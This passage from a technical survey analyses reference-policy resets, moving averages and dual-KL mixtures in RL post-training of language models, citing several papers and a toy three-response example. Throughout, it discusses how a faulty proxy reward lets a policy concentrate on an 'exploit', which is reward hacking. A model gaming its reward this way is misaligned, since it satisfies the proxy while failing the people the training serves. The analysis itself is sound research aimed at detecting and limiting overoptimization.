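If each round's optimal policy becomes the reference for the next, the policy after k rounds is the optimum for the original reference policy with a penalty strength of β/k. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. As k grows, the effective penalty goes to zero and the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most β · log(1/p)/k, where p is the original probability of a top-scoring response.

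*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference policy as a choice between two objectives. Training optimizes the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy if that policy stays fixed, but the reward alone if developers replace the policy every iteration.

The three-response example shows what this does when the reward is faulty. With the same proxy rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, β = 0.5 and a reset after every round, the results are:

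| Rounds | Effective penalty | Mediocre answer | Better answer | Exploit | Average true value | KL from the round's reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 3.67 |
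| 5 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.22 |

With the original reference policy, the exploit would have stayed at 6% indefinitely. After five rounds it has 94%, and the average true value is below its starting point. A developer who monitored only the divergence from the current reference policy would see small numbers throughout, shrinking in the last two rounds, while the divergence from the original policy grows to 4.2 nats.

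Shu and colleagues show that the average proxy reward rises along this path at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls. By the same calculation, average true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward. True value therefore rises while better responses tend to score higher, and falls once the remaining differences in score come mostly from the exploit. In the example, the decline begins shortly after the second round.

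### Why developers might still use resets

Since k rounds end at the same policy as one round with a smaller β, the benefit of resets must come from the training process. Each new round samples from an improved policy, so training includes good responses that the original policy rarely gives. Shu and colleagues prove that sampling this way is more likely to find a high-reward response than drawing the same total number of samples from the original policy.

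The proof assumes exact rounds, but a real round can't directly raise the probability of a response that was never sampled. The proof applies equally to exploits. With eight samples per prompt, the exploit in the example has an 8% chance of appearing at least once under the original policy and a 91% chance after two rounds.

Their experiments trained Qwen models on responses from the reference policy, weighted by exp(r/β). On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 90.67% with one fixed set of responses and 91.69% when the researchers kept replacing the reference policy and drawing new responses. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, a 9-billion-parameter model went from 92.39% to 94.13%. These results come from single runs without matched budgets, and the rewards came from checking answers, so they give little evidence about resets with a learned reward model.

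The reward can also change between rounds. Li and colleagues show that the rewards then add up, so that after N rounds

π_N ∝ π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/β ).

Suppose the developers in the example notice the exploit after two rounds and correct its reward to 0. After three more rounds, the better answer has a probability of 0.90 and the exploit 0.04. Without the correction, the exploit would have a probability of 0.94. Resets are therefore much safer when developers keep repairing the reward model. However, the two faulty rewards remain in the exponent permanently, so the exploit is still about 55 times as likely, relative to the mediocre answer, as it was originally.

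### A moving average slows the policy without stopping it

Updating the reference as a moving average of the policy has the same long-run effect as resetting it. If the policy and the reference both stop changing, their parameters must be equal, because otherwise the average would still be moving toward the policy. The divergence between them and its gradient are then zero, so the penalty has no effect on the policy's updates. Training can therefore settle only at a point where it could also settle without the penalty.

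Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out what happens on the way. Let δ be the gap between θ and θ_ref, s the learning rate, g the reward gradient, and λ a measure of how strongly a change in the parameters affects the policy's responses. If g and λ change slowly, then along any one direction the gap follows

δ_new = (η − sβλ) · δ + s · g.

The gap settles at s · g / (1 − η + sβλ) if sβλ is below 1 + η. When sβλ is between η and 1 + η, the gap swings back and forth before settling, and when sβλ is above 1 + η, the swings grow. These conditions determine whether training is stable, not whether the policy stays near the original.

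When the gap is constant, the policy and its reference move at the same speed. Substituting the gap into the update gives a speed of (1 − η)/(1 − η + sβλ) times the speed without a penalty. With η = 0.99 and sβλ = 0.01, the policy moves half as fast as it would without the penalty, but it keeps moving for as long as the reward gradient persists. With a fixed reference policy, η is 1 and the speed falls to zero.

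Zhang and Ba tested the moving average on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. The base algorithm was GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Replacing its fixed reference policy with a moving average raised the average score on seven question sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. A separate change to how they calculated the KL divergence raised it further, to about 42%. They consider the rewards in this kind of training reliable, which makes a weaker penalty less risky, but they still needed a small penalty to keep training from collapsing.

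### A mixture keeps part of the penalty

The mixture rule follows from penalizing the policy for leaving both the original and the previous policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, propose this dual-KL objective:

E[ A(x, y) ] − β · [ α · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + (1 − α) · KL( π ‖ π_t ) ].

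A is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the average reward that π_t earns on that prompt. Subtracting this average doesn't affect the optimum.

Their equivalence proposition states that the two penalties amount to a single penalty for leaving the mixture of π₀ and π_t. This is a case of the earlier result that several weighted reference policies act like a single one, except that here one of them changes every round. The exact solution of one round is therefore

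π_{t+1} ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp( r/β ).

Repeating the round shows where the policy settles. Write π_t as π₀ · exp( c_t · r/β ), apart from the constant, so that c_t counts how many times the reward has entered the exponent. Then

c_{t+1} = (1 − α) · c_t + 1.

Starting from zero, this gives 1, then 1 + (1 − α), then 1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)², and so on, a geometric series that approaches 1/α. The policy settles at

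π ∝ π₀ · exp( r/(αβ) ),

which is the optimum for the original reference policy with penalty strength αβ. The objective explains this directly. At rest, π and π_t are equal, so the penalty for leaving π_t disappears and only αβ · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) remains.

In the three-response example with α = 0.5, c_t rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The probabilities are 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24 after five rounds, and they settle near 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Two rounds with full resets give the same final values, but further mixture rounds don't change them. Old rewards also lose influence under a mixture. If the developers correct the exploit's reward after two rounds, the exploit's probability falls to about 0.01 after three more, although the better answer reaches only 0.41, compared with 0.90 with resets.

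The original policy's weight also sets the speed of convergence. The distance between c_t and its limit is multiplied by 1 − α each round, so it halves every round with α = 0.5 but takes about seven rounds to halve with α = 0.1. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar constant rate for training on pairwise preferences. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses the same kind of update but sets the penalty for leaving the original policy independently of the learning rate, so changing the learning rate affects how fast training moves but not where it settles.

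The effect of the mixture depends on which policy stays in it. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026), a study of automatic control, finds that a controller stops exploring if each policy becomes the next reference unchanged. Its method prevents this by flattening the policy's distribution before it becomes the reference. Flattening is equivalent to a mixture with a uniform distribution in place of π₀, so it preserves variety but not the original policy's preferences. In the example with α = 0.5, flattening would let the exploit reach 87%.

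### Early stopping and unfinished rounds

With a fixed reference policy, training approaches the optimum and falls short of it if stopped early. Resetting the reference after each round removes that limit. Suppose each round gets only halfway, adding r/(2β) to the exponent instead of r/β. Ten such rounds produce the same policy as five complete ones, so stopping each round early delays the loss of the penalty but doesn't prevent it.

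The number of resets therefore controls the strength of the penalty. The effective penalty is β/2 after two complete rounds and still β/3 after three. In the example, stopping soon after the second round gives the highest true value, but developers usually can't observe that point.

Real training also departs from the exact path, because it sees only a sample of responses and changing the answer to one prompt affects others. Shu and colleagues bound the cost of this drift. Over K rounds, the average reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's reward by at most

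β · D/K + R²/(8β) + β · ε.

D is the comparison policy's divergence from the original policy, R is the range of the rewards, and ε is the average drift per round. More rounds shrink the bound's first term but not the drift term. The bound also applies to the reward used in training, so a policy can do well under it and still be overoptimized.

*Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* cites earlier work showing that mirror descent averages errors over its iterations. This can happen because, in the exponent's sum, random errors that differ between rounds partly cancel while the true differences in reward accumulate. A flaw that the reward model repeats every round also accumulates.

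### The dual-KL experiments

He and colleagues argue that standard PPO becomes too restrictive as training proceeds, because the policy must stay close to both the previous policy and an increasingly distant original. They compared PPO with two variants that use both KL penalties. Dual-PPO drops the clip, and Dual-PPO-Clip keeps it. All three trained on a dataset of requests for help, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the results on 1,000 test prompts. The fourth column here multiplies their settings for α and β:

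| Method | α | β | αβ | Average reward | Wins against original | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | n/a | 0.03 | 0.03 | 9.07 | 80.87% | n/a |
| Dual-PPO | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 9.52 | 88.40% | 58.52% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.58 | 90.37% | 60.39% |

For PPO, the fourth column repeats β. The variants clearly scored higher, but their effective penalties were three to five times weaker than PPO's. If training solved every round exactly, a fixed reference policy with penalty strength αβ would lead to the same policies. A weaker penalty probably isn't the whole explanation, since He and colleagues also tried PPO with β as low as 0.01 and chose 0.03. But the variants also used three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reference policy.

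The judge also supplied the rewards during training, so these figures mainly measure how well each method optimized its proxy reward. PPO had a similar win rate of 80.6% on the same task when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but the paper reports no independent judgments of the two variants.

He and colleagues did use an independent judge for their main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). It samples responses from the current policy and fine-tunes on them, giving each a weight of

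( π₀/π_t )^α · exp( A/β ),

with a cap of 20. GPT-4-Turbo preferred DAR's answers to the original model's 98.3% of the time on summarization, 93.2% on helpfulness and 85.8% on harmlessness. GRPO's figures were 83.0%, 86.9% and 85.5%, so the advantage was large on summarization and negligible on harmlessness.

DAR also achieved higher reward at a given reported KL divergence, but the paper uses a weighted divergence for DAR, with a weight of only 0.1 on the distance from the original policy. This makes DAR look closer to the original policy than it is, so the comparison can't show that DAR gains more reward for the same total movement.

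The results for different α values fit the theory better. Lowering α raised performance and made responses longer. At α = 0, where the theory predicts no lasting penalty, the model gave needlessly long answers and 8% of them never reached an end marker.

In practice, DAR is far from an exact solution. In these experiments, β was 0.05 and DAR rescaled advantages to a standard deviation of 1. When π₀ and π_t agree on a response, the weight reaches the cap at an advantage of just 0.15. For a response one standard deviation above average, the weight stays at the cap until the response's log probability has risen about 170 nats above its original value. The pull toward the original policy therefore hardly affects the best-scoring responses, and αβ is only a rough guide to the penalty. On a separate dataset, He and colleagues used α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, where the cap matters much less. DAR still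 did best there, with a 54.2% win rate against the original model on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 52.3% for the next-best method.

### How much the result depends on the starting policy

Two training runs may start from slightly different models, for example because the developers picked different checkpoints. *Mirror Descent Beyond Euclidean Stability* (Vansover-Hager, Schliserman and colleagues, 2026) studies how much mirror descent can magnify such a difference. Its results for KL divergence apply directly to the idealized case where the reference policy is reset after every round.

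In the three-response example, suppose a second run starts with the exploit at 0.011 instead of 0.010. The gap between the runs grows from 0.001 to 0.006 after one reset round, 0.019 after two and 0.023 after three, then shrinks as both runs converge on the exploit. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even with fixed rewards, the gap grows exponentially with the number of steps until it is a sizable fraction of the largest possible gap. Ordinary gradient descent on smooth convex problems, by contrast, keeps small differences small. The growth comes from rare responses, because a tiny change in their probability is a large relative change, and every policy over enough possible responses has some rare ones.

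A natural remedy is to add a penalty of strength μ for moving away from the starting policy. For KL divergence and fixed rewards, this is the mixture rule with αβ = μ. The policy settles at π₀ · exp( r/μ ), so a small difference in π₀ grows by a factor of at most about exp( R/μ ), where R is again the range of the rewards. In the example with μ = 0.25, the gap still grows from 0.001 to 0.019, but then it stops growing.

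That limit is loose when the penalty is small. With μ at 0.009, the value of αβ for Dual-PPO-Clip, a reward range of only 0.1 allows a factor of about 67,000. Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove that exponential growth in 1/μ is unavoidable in the worst case for KL divergence. Anchoring at the start works much better for distance measures that don't become steep near zero. With those measures, the final gap is at most a constant multiple of the initial gap, plus a term that shrinks as training continues.

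Anchoring every run to the same fixed policy, whatever its starting point, also removes the problem for KL divergence. The runs then share an optimum, and the starting policy's influence fades. The proven bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. A developer comparing several SFT checkpoints could penalize every run for diverging from the same reference policy. The result would still depend on that policy, and a stable process can reach an exploit as reliably as a good answer.

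These are worst-case results for convex problems, with the starting difference and the objective chosen to produce the worst outcome. Vansover-Hager and colleagues do not establish how large the effect is for typical differences, or whether methods that rely on clipping instead of a KL penalty behave the same way.

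## Experiments and theory on resetting the reference policy

If training solves every round exactly, k reference resets lead to the same policy as dividing the penalty strength β by k. A reset can therefore help only if it leads training to a good policy that a smaller β would not reach in practice. Several experiments and one theory suggest that it can. A study of repeated training on learned reward models found evidence against this, although it didn't test resets on their own.

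### Trust Region DPO

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) add reference updates to DPO and call the result Trust Region DPO. One version resets the reference policy every τ steps. The other moves the reference a fraction α of the way toward the policy after every step. They make the same change to KTO and to IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the policy's margin Δ to exceed the reference margin Δ_ref by exactly 1/(2β).

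This work starts from a known problem with DPO. During training, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall. DPO only compares the two, so its loss improves as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to unrated responses outside the data.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that once both probabilities have begun to fall, the shape of the loss makes the decline hard to reverse. Let z = β · (Δ − Δ_ref), which starts at zero and grows during training. One part of the loss's curvature is proportional to σ(z) · σ(−z), which falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.045 at z = 3. The other part is proportional to σ(−z), which also shrinks as z grows, so the loss surface flattens. A reset returns z to zero and restores the curvature.

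They tested this on a toy problem with nine possible sequences of actions. A tiny neural network first learned to imitate three of them and was then trained on a single preference between two of the three. Over 100 runs, DPO and IPO with a fixed reference moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With either kind of reference update, the preferred sequence gained probability and the seven others lost it. KTO didn't show the problem even with a fixed reference.

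The toy problem shows that resetting the reference policy can help, but not why. A reset restores the size of DPO's gradient updates, so the benefit might come from the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. IPO also fits the curvature hypothesis poorly, because part of its curvature doesn't shrink as training proceeds.

### Results on summaries and chat benchmarks

GPT-4 compared models trained with and without reference updates on their summaries of 500 posts from the TL;DR summarization task. The comparisons covered nine combinations of three Pythia model sizes and three training methods. Resets won more comparisons than they lost in eight of the nine, and moving averages did so in only four. For DPO on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, resets won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%, with the rest tied. If DPO worked equally well with and without resets, chance would produce a gap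 that large about one time in twenty.

These models reset their reference every 512 steps. The dataset has 73,396 preference pairs, and one pass in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps. Each run therefore had a single reset, with about a tenth of training left and the learning rate already low. A gain from such a late change is surprising, and it provides little evidence about the effect of repeated resets.

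More frequent updates did badly here. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO with a reset every 64 steps won 30.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 59.6%. A moving average with α = 0.8 won 19.0% and lost 75.4%. One would expect this if frequent updates remove most of the penalty.

The gains were larger on general chat benchmarks. The table shows win rates in percent for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and the AlpacaEval 2 rates are adjusted for answer length. "Base" models had only a first round of fine-tuning on example conversations, while "Instruct" models had already been through Meta's own training.

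| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, fixed reference | Moving average | Resets | Arena-Hard, fixed reference | Moving average | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Base, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Base, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
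| Instruct, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |

These runs used α = 0.8 and a reset every 32 steps, or about 14 resets. The same α had lost heavily on summarization, so the best setting clearly differs between tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared many settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and the table shows the best ones for DPO and IPO on the Base model, so some of the gain may come from choosing settings on the test. But every reset interval they report for DPO on that model, from 16 to 256 steps, beat the fixed reference.

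The most useful experiment tested whether lowering β would work as well as updating the reference policy. GPT-4 rated answers in conversations about provocative topics for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. As β fell and the policies moved further from the SFT model, ratings for ordinary DPO began to drop. With reference updates, ratings peaked higher and held up better at the same KL divergence. Lowering β therefore did not reproduce the benefit of updating the reference in this setting. This doesn't contradict the β/k result, which assumes exact solutions, because DPO learns from a limited set of pairs and stops after one pass.

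Versions of GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, so the scores are proxies. If reference updates push a model further toward the outputs GPT-4 rates highly, its scores would rise whether or not people thought it had improved. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether better ways to evaluate alignment methods exist.

### Resets in prolonged training

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes a long training effort at NVIDIA that used a recipe called ProRL. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in math, coding, science, logic and instruction following. Programs checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. The base algorithm was GRPO with a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

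When they extended the first run, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. At other points, scores stopped improving and the divergence from the reference policy suddenly rose. They responded with a "hard reset", which replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and clears the optimizer's state. After the first reset, training continued with the same settings and validation scores improved again.

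Liu and colleagues explain that the KL term can come to dominate the loss. With β = 0.0001 that sounds unlikely, since a divergence of 100 nats costs only 0.01. Their formula for estimating the divergence may be part of the answer. For each sample it computes

π_ref/π − log( π_ref/π ) − 1.

This estimate averages to the KL divergence over many samples, but single values can be very large. If the policy gives a sample a probability of 0.01% and the reference gives it 50%, the estimate is about 4,990, and the penalty is 0.5 even with this small β. A reset removes such gaps by making the two policies equal.

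However, the optimizer reset is another possible explanation. The optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients, and clearing those averages could stabilize training by itself. Later stages also added new data, penalized answers that never ended, doubled the number of samples per problem and lengthened the context window. The finished model beat the starting one by 14.7% on math and 13.9% on coding, but it is unclear how much of that came from the new reference policies.

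### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026) gives a reason why resets might help even when the reward is perfect. The reason concerns how training reaches the optimum rather than where the optimum is.

The theory starts with coverage, which measures how easily a policy produces a best response. Let Y* be the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt x. Then

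C(π) = average over prompts of 1 / π(Y* | x).

C is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better. If the policy gives a best response 17% of the time on every prompt, C is about 6.

The simplest algorithm in the analysis is REINFORCE, on which PPO and GRPO build. Suppose each response y has its own adjustable score θ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(θ(y)). With learning rate s and average reward r̄, one exact step changes the score by

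s · π(y) · [ r(y) − r̄ ].

The factor π(y) causes the problem because it makes updates large for common responses and small for rare ones, even if the rare ones are better.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a bad one (reward 0, probability 0.10), a very good one (reward 0.99, probability 0.73) and a best one (reward 1, probability 0.17). The average reward is 0.893. Before multiplying by s, the very good response's score rises by 0.071 and the best response's by only 0.018. After a step with s = 0.2, the average reward rises to 0.895, but the best response's probability falls from 17.0% to 16.9% while the very good response's probability rises.

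In this small example the loss is slight and training eventually reverses it. The paper's first theorem gives a problem where the loss becomes extreme, even though the starting policy has C of at most 6 and the rewards are at most 1. To come within ε of the highest possible reward and stay there, the policy must first pass through a stage where C grows exponentially in 1/√ε while the average reward rises. By then the best response is so rare that its updates are almost zero, and recovery also takes exponentially many steps.

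The theorem holds for every strength of KL penalty, because a penalty for leaving the starting policy must be weak if the policy is to improve much. β must shrink in proportion to ε to allow a result within ε of the maximum. A weak penalty does little to protect the best response. In the example, dropping that response entirely and scaling up the others would add only 0.19 nats of divergence, which lowers the objective by 0.0019 at β = 0.01. The penalty adds β · log(π₀/π) to the effective reward of a response that has become rarer, but this bonus grows slowly as the response's probability falls, and the update multiplies it by that tiny probability.

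Resets allow a much stronger penalty, with β about as large as the rewards. Each round's target is then close to the current policy, so training reaches it in fewer steps and is less likely to lose the best response. In the example, one exact round at β = 1 raises the best response's probability from 17.0% to 18.3%. The next round starts from there, so small gains accumulate over many resets. In the paper's analysis of PPO without clipping, no response falls below about 1/55 of its target probability during a round.

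Real training can't solve a round exactly, so the second main theorem allows for errors. After T rounds, the average reward is within

β · log( 2C₀ ) / T

of the maximum, where C₀ is the starting policy's coverage. On most prompts, the policy also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting policy did, in every round. With C₀ = 6, β = 1 and T = 100, the reward is within 0.025 of the maximum, and "most prompts" means at least 79%. But the theorem requires each round to end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its target. Practitioners often take one to four gradient steps before collecting new responses, which is unlikely to come anywhere near that.

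For PPO without clipping, the number of steps grows at most as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. For REINFORCE with a fixed reference, it can grow exponentially in 1/√ε, which is far worse once ε is small enough. These rates leave out constants, so they don't show at what accuracy resets become worthwhile. The full guarantees also assume a simplified model in which the policy adjusts weights on fixed features and the reward is linear in the same features. Each response counts as a single action, so the guarantees don't cover tasks with many steps.

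The theory's most important assumption is that the reward is the true goal. The "best response" is always the one with the highest reward, which in the earlier three-response example is the exploit. The original policy gives the exploit a probability of 1%, so coverage is 100, and the theorem implies that training with resets will preserve the exploit and eventually concentrate on it. A fixed reference might instead leave training stuck on a decent answer, which would be better. The theory therefore makes resets more attractive if the reward is sound, but more dangerous if it is flawed.

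### Iterated training with learned rewards

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the case where developers repeatedly repair a faulty reward. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a simulated rater compared the answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons, then used it to train the policy with PPO.

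The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the simulated rater and supplied the gold score. The experiments ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four seeds.

The researchers compared starting a round of training from the SFT model, from the last policy, and from an average of the last policy and the policy that had begun the previous round.

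Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust option. Combined with a reward model trained on the data from all rounds so far, it gave the best gold scores at a given KL divergence, although the gains became small after the third round. Policies that continued from the last policy overoptimized in both the first and second rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Averaging did better than continuing and improved from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

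The failure is striking because each round had a new reward model, trained on the current policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues attribute it partly to falling entropy. A policy that produces only a few different responses rarely samples anything better, so an improved reward model has little to reinforce. Another reason may be that rewards add up over repeated resets, so a policy that continues with a new reference each time keeps the mistakes of all four reward models, while one that restarts with the SFT model as its reference keeps only those of the latest.

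But the runs that continued from the last policy differed from the runs that restarted in both their starting policy and their reference policy. When a round started from an average, that average also served as the reference policy, and continuing is the special case where the average gives the last policy all the weight.

The starting policy probably mattered more than the reference. The study used a β of 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost just 0.02 in reward. In the first round, gold scores collapsed beyond roughly that distance, so the penalty was plainly too weak to prevent the collapse. With a penalty this small, moving the reference can't have changed the objective much. The study is therefore good evidence against continuing from an overoptimized policy, but much weaker evidence against resetting the reference.

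### Deciding when to accept a new reference

A developer could also reset the reference only when the new policy passes a test. Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, propose a rule of this kind called Evolving DPO, or EvoDPO. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model writes candidate solutions to a task, a program scores them, and DPO trains the model on pairs in which one solution scored clearly higher. At the end of each phase, the system picks a candidate reference from recent checkpoints, trading its score against its divergence from the current reference. It accepts the candidate if

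score gain ≥ ε and estimated KL divergence ≤ δ,

where δ is a fixed budget.

The budget was 0.002 nats per token, averaged over preferred answers. The rule required a tiny gain over the current reference, and in one task it accepted candidates that scored up to 0.0007 lower.

The system accepted 67.5% of candidates on a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses between options whose payoffs drift over time, and 37.0% when designing training losses for a physics model. It accepted only 4.0% on planning short tours and 7.7% on packing items into bins, both combinatorial problems.

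Jeon and colleagues compared a fixed reference with EvoDPO alone and with their full system, which adds larger language models that suggest improvements and adjust the training settings:

| Task | Fixed reference | EvoDPO alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit score (higher is better) | −0.5023 | −0.5023 | −0.4993 |
| Physics error (lower is better) | 0.001829 | 0.000353 | 0.000077 |
| Tour score (higher is better) | −262.8 | −261.8 | −259.5 |
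| Packing score (higher is better) | −2,023.7 | −2,004.7 | −1,969.4 |

Updating the reference cut the physics error by about four-fifths, improved the two combinatorial scores by 1% or less and made no difference on the bandit problem. According to an appendix, the runs labeled "EvoDPO alone" had the acceptance test switched off or set to accept everything, so they measure the effect of a moving reference without the test. The full system adds the test and the helper models together, so no result isolates the test's effect.

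The rule's budget applies to each update separately, so it doesn't cap the total distance from the original policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten updates in the same direction could bring the reference's divergence from the original policy to about 100 times the limit for a single update.

An acceptance test is also limited by the score it uses. In the three-response example, the average proxy reward rises every round, so a test based on the proxy would approve every reset. A test based on true value would approve the first two updates and reject the third, but the policy would still go on training against the second round's reference and settle with the exploit at 60%. An acceptance test therefore needs a score that the reward model's flaws don't affect, and developers would also have to go back to the accepted policy when a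 candidate fails.

### Does reward quality explain the disagreement?

The simplest explanation for these results is that resets help when the reward is sound and hurt when it is faulty. Most of the evidence fits:

| Work | Source of reward or preferences | Start of each round | Result of moving the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Fixed preference pairs | Last policy | Usually better, worse if too frequent |
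| Liu and colleagues | Programs that check answers | Last policy | Scores recovered, with the optimizer also reset |
| *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* | The true reward, by assumption | Last policy | Avoids exponential delays |
| Wolf and colleagues | Learned reward, retrained each round | SFT model or last policy | Worse, with the start also changed |
| Jeon and colleagues | Programs that score solutions | Last policy | Better on three tasks, equal on one |

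The iterated study also provides some support. Starting from an average of earlier policies worked considerably better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with those of 70 million. Larger reward models tend to be harder to overoptimize, so the policies carried less damage into the next round.

Trust Region DPO fits the reward-quality explanation less well, since it improved results without a reliable reward. That may be because DPO learned from fixed responses and couldn't find new ones that exploit a reward model, or because the GPT-4 judges missed some of the harm. In the iterated study, continuing from the last policy failed even as the reward models improved. If reward quality is the explanation, it must matter a great deal in the early rounds, because better reward models in later rounds didn't undo the damage.

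The studies also used different algorithms, models and penalty strengths, so comparing them doesn't settle the question. The two that used reinforcement learning on language models both set β so low that the reference may have had little influence on the average update.

None of these works varied the reward, the starting policy and the reference policy separately. Wolf and colleagues' set-up would allow this, because the gold model could supply the training reward as well as the final score. Each round could start from the SFT model or the previous round's policy, use either one as its reference, and train on either the learned reward or the gold one. These works lack runs that continue from the previous policy with the SFT model as reference, or restart from the SFT model with the previous policy as reference. The experiment would need a β large enough for the penalty to affect the results,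 and a control with a fixed reference and a penalty of β/k to match the runs with k resets.

If the effect of resets depends on reward quality, they should help with the gold reward and hurt with the learned one, whichever policy training starts from. If the damage comes from the starting policy, continuing from an overoptimized policy should fail even with the SFT model as the reference. Under the exact formula, the starting policy makes no difference, so such a failure would show that the problem comes from the training process, not the objective.

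## Reward baselines and group averages

Replacing the reference policy changes the objective because the KL penalty differs from one response to another. Most training algorithms also use a reward baseline, a number they subtract from each reward before updating the policy. This reference point can change at every training step, but it usually doesn't affect what training optimizes.

### Subtracting a baseline

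REINFORCE and the algorithms built on it follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters θ raises the average reward fastest. For a single prompt it equals E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y) ], where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward adds only the term −b · E[ ∇ log π(y) ], and

E[ ∇ log π(y) ] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y) / π(y)

= ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

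The probabilities sum to 1, so the extra term is zero for any b that doesn't depend on the sampled response. The baseline may still depend on the prompt, the current policy or the rewards from earlier batches. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof for individual tokens, where the baseline may also depend on the text written so far.

A baseline changes how noisy the updates are. Suppose a policy gives two responses 50% probability each, their rewards are 10 and 11, and one parameter shifts probability toward the better response. Without a baseline, training pushes the parameter up by 5.5 when it samples the better response and down by 5 when it samples the worse one, for an average of +0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample pushes the parameter up by 0.25.

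The proof covers the first update on each batch. When PPO reuses a batch for further updates, clipping limits how much it increases the probability of responses that scored above the baseline and how much it decreases the probability of those that scored below. The baseline then determines which limit applies to a response, so it can affect the result.

### When the average includes the response itself

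GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward, μ, as the baseline. That average includes the reward of the response it is subtracted from, which breaks the condition in the proof. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only changes the scale. If bᵢ is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses, then μ = ( rᵢ + (G − 1) · bᵢ ) / G, and so

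rᵢ − μ = (G − 1)/G · ( rᵢ − bᵢ ).

The other responses are independent samples, so bᵢ is a valid baseline. In groups of eight, including the response itself in the average shrinks every prompt's expected gradient to 7/8 of its size, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that. If the loss has a separate KL penalty, the penalty doesn't shrink, so its effective strength rises from β to 8β/7.

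The argument fails if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Suppose developers want varied answers, so they sample two responses at a time and give both a bonus if they differ. The bonus raises both rewards and their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes it, and training never encourages variety. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes this failure.

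### Dividing by the standard deviation

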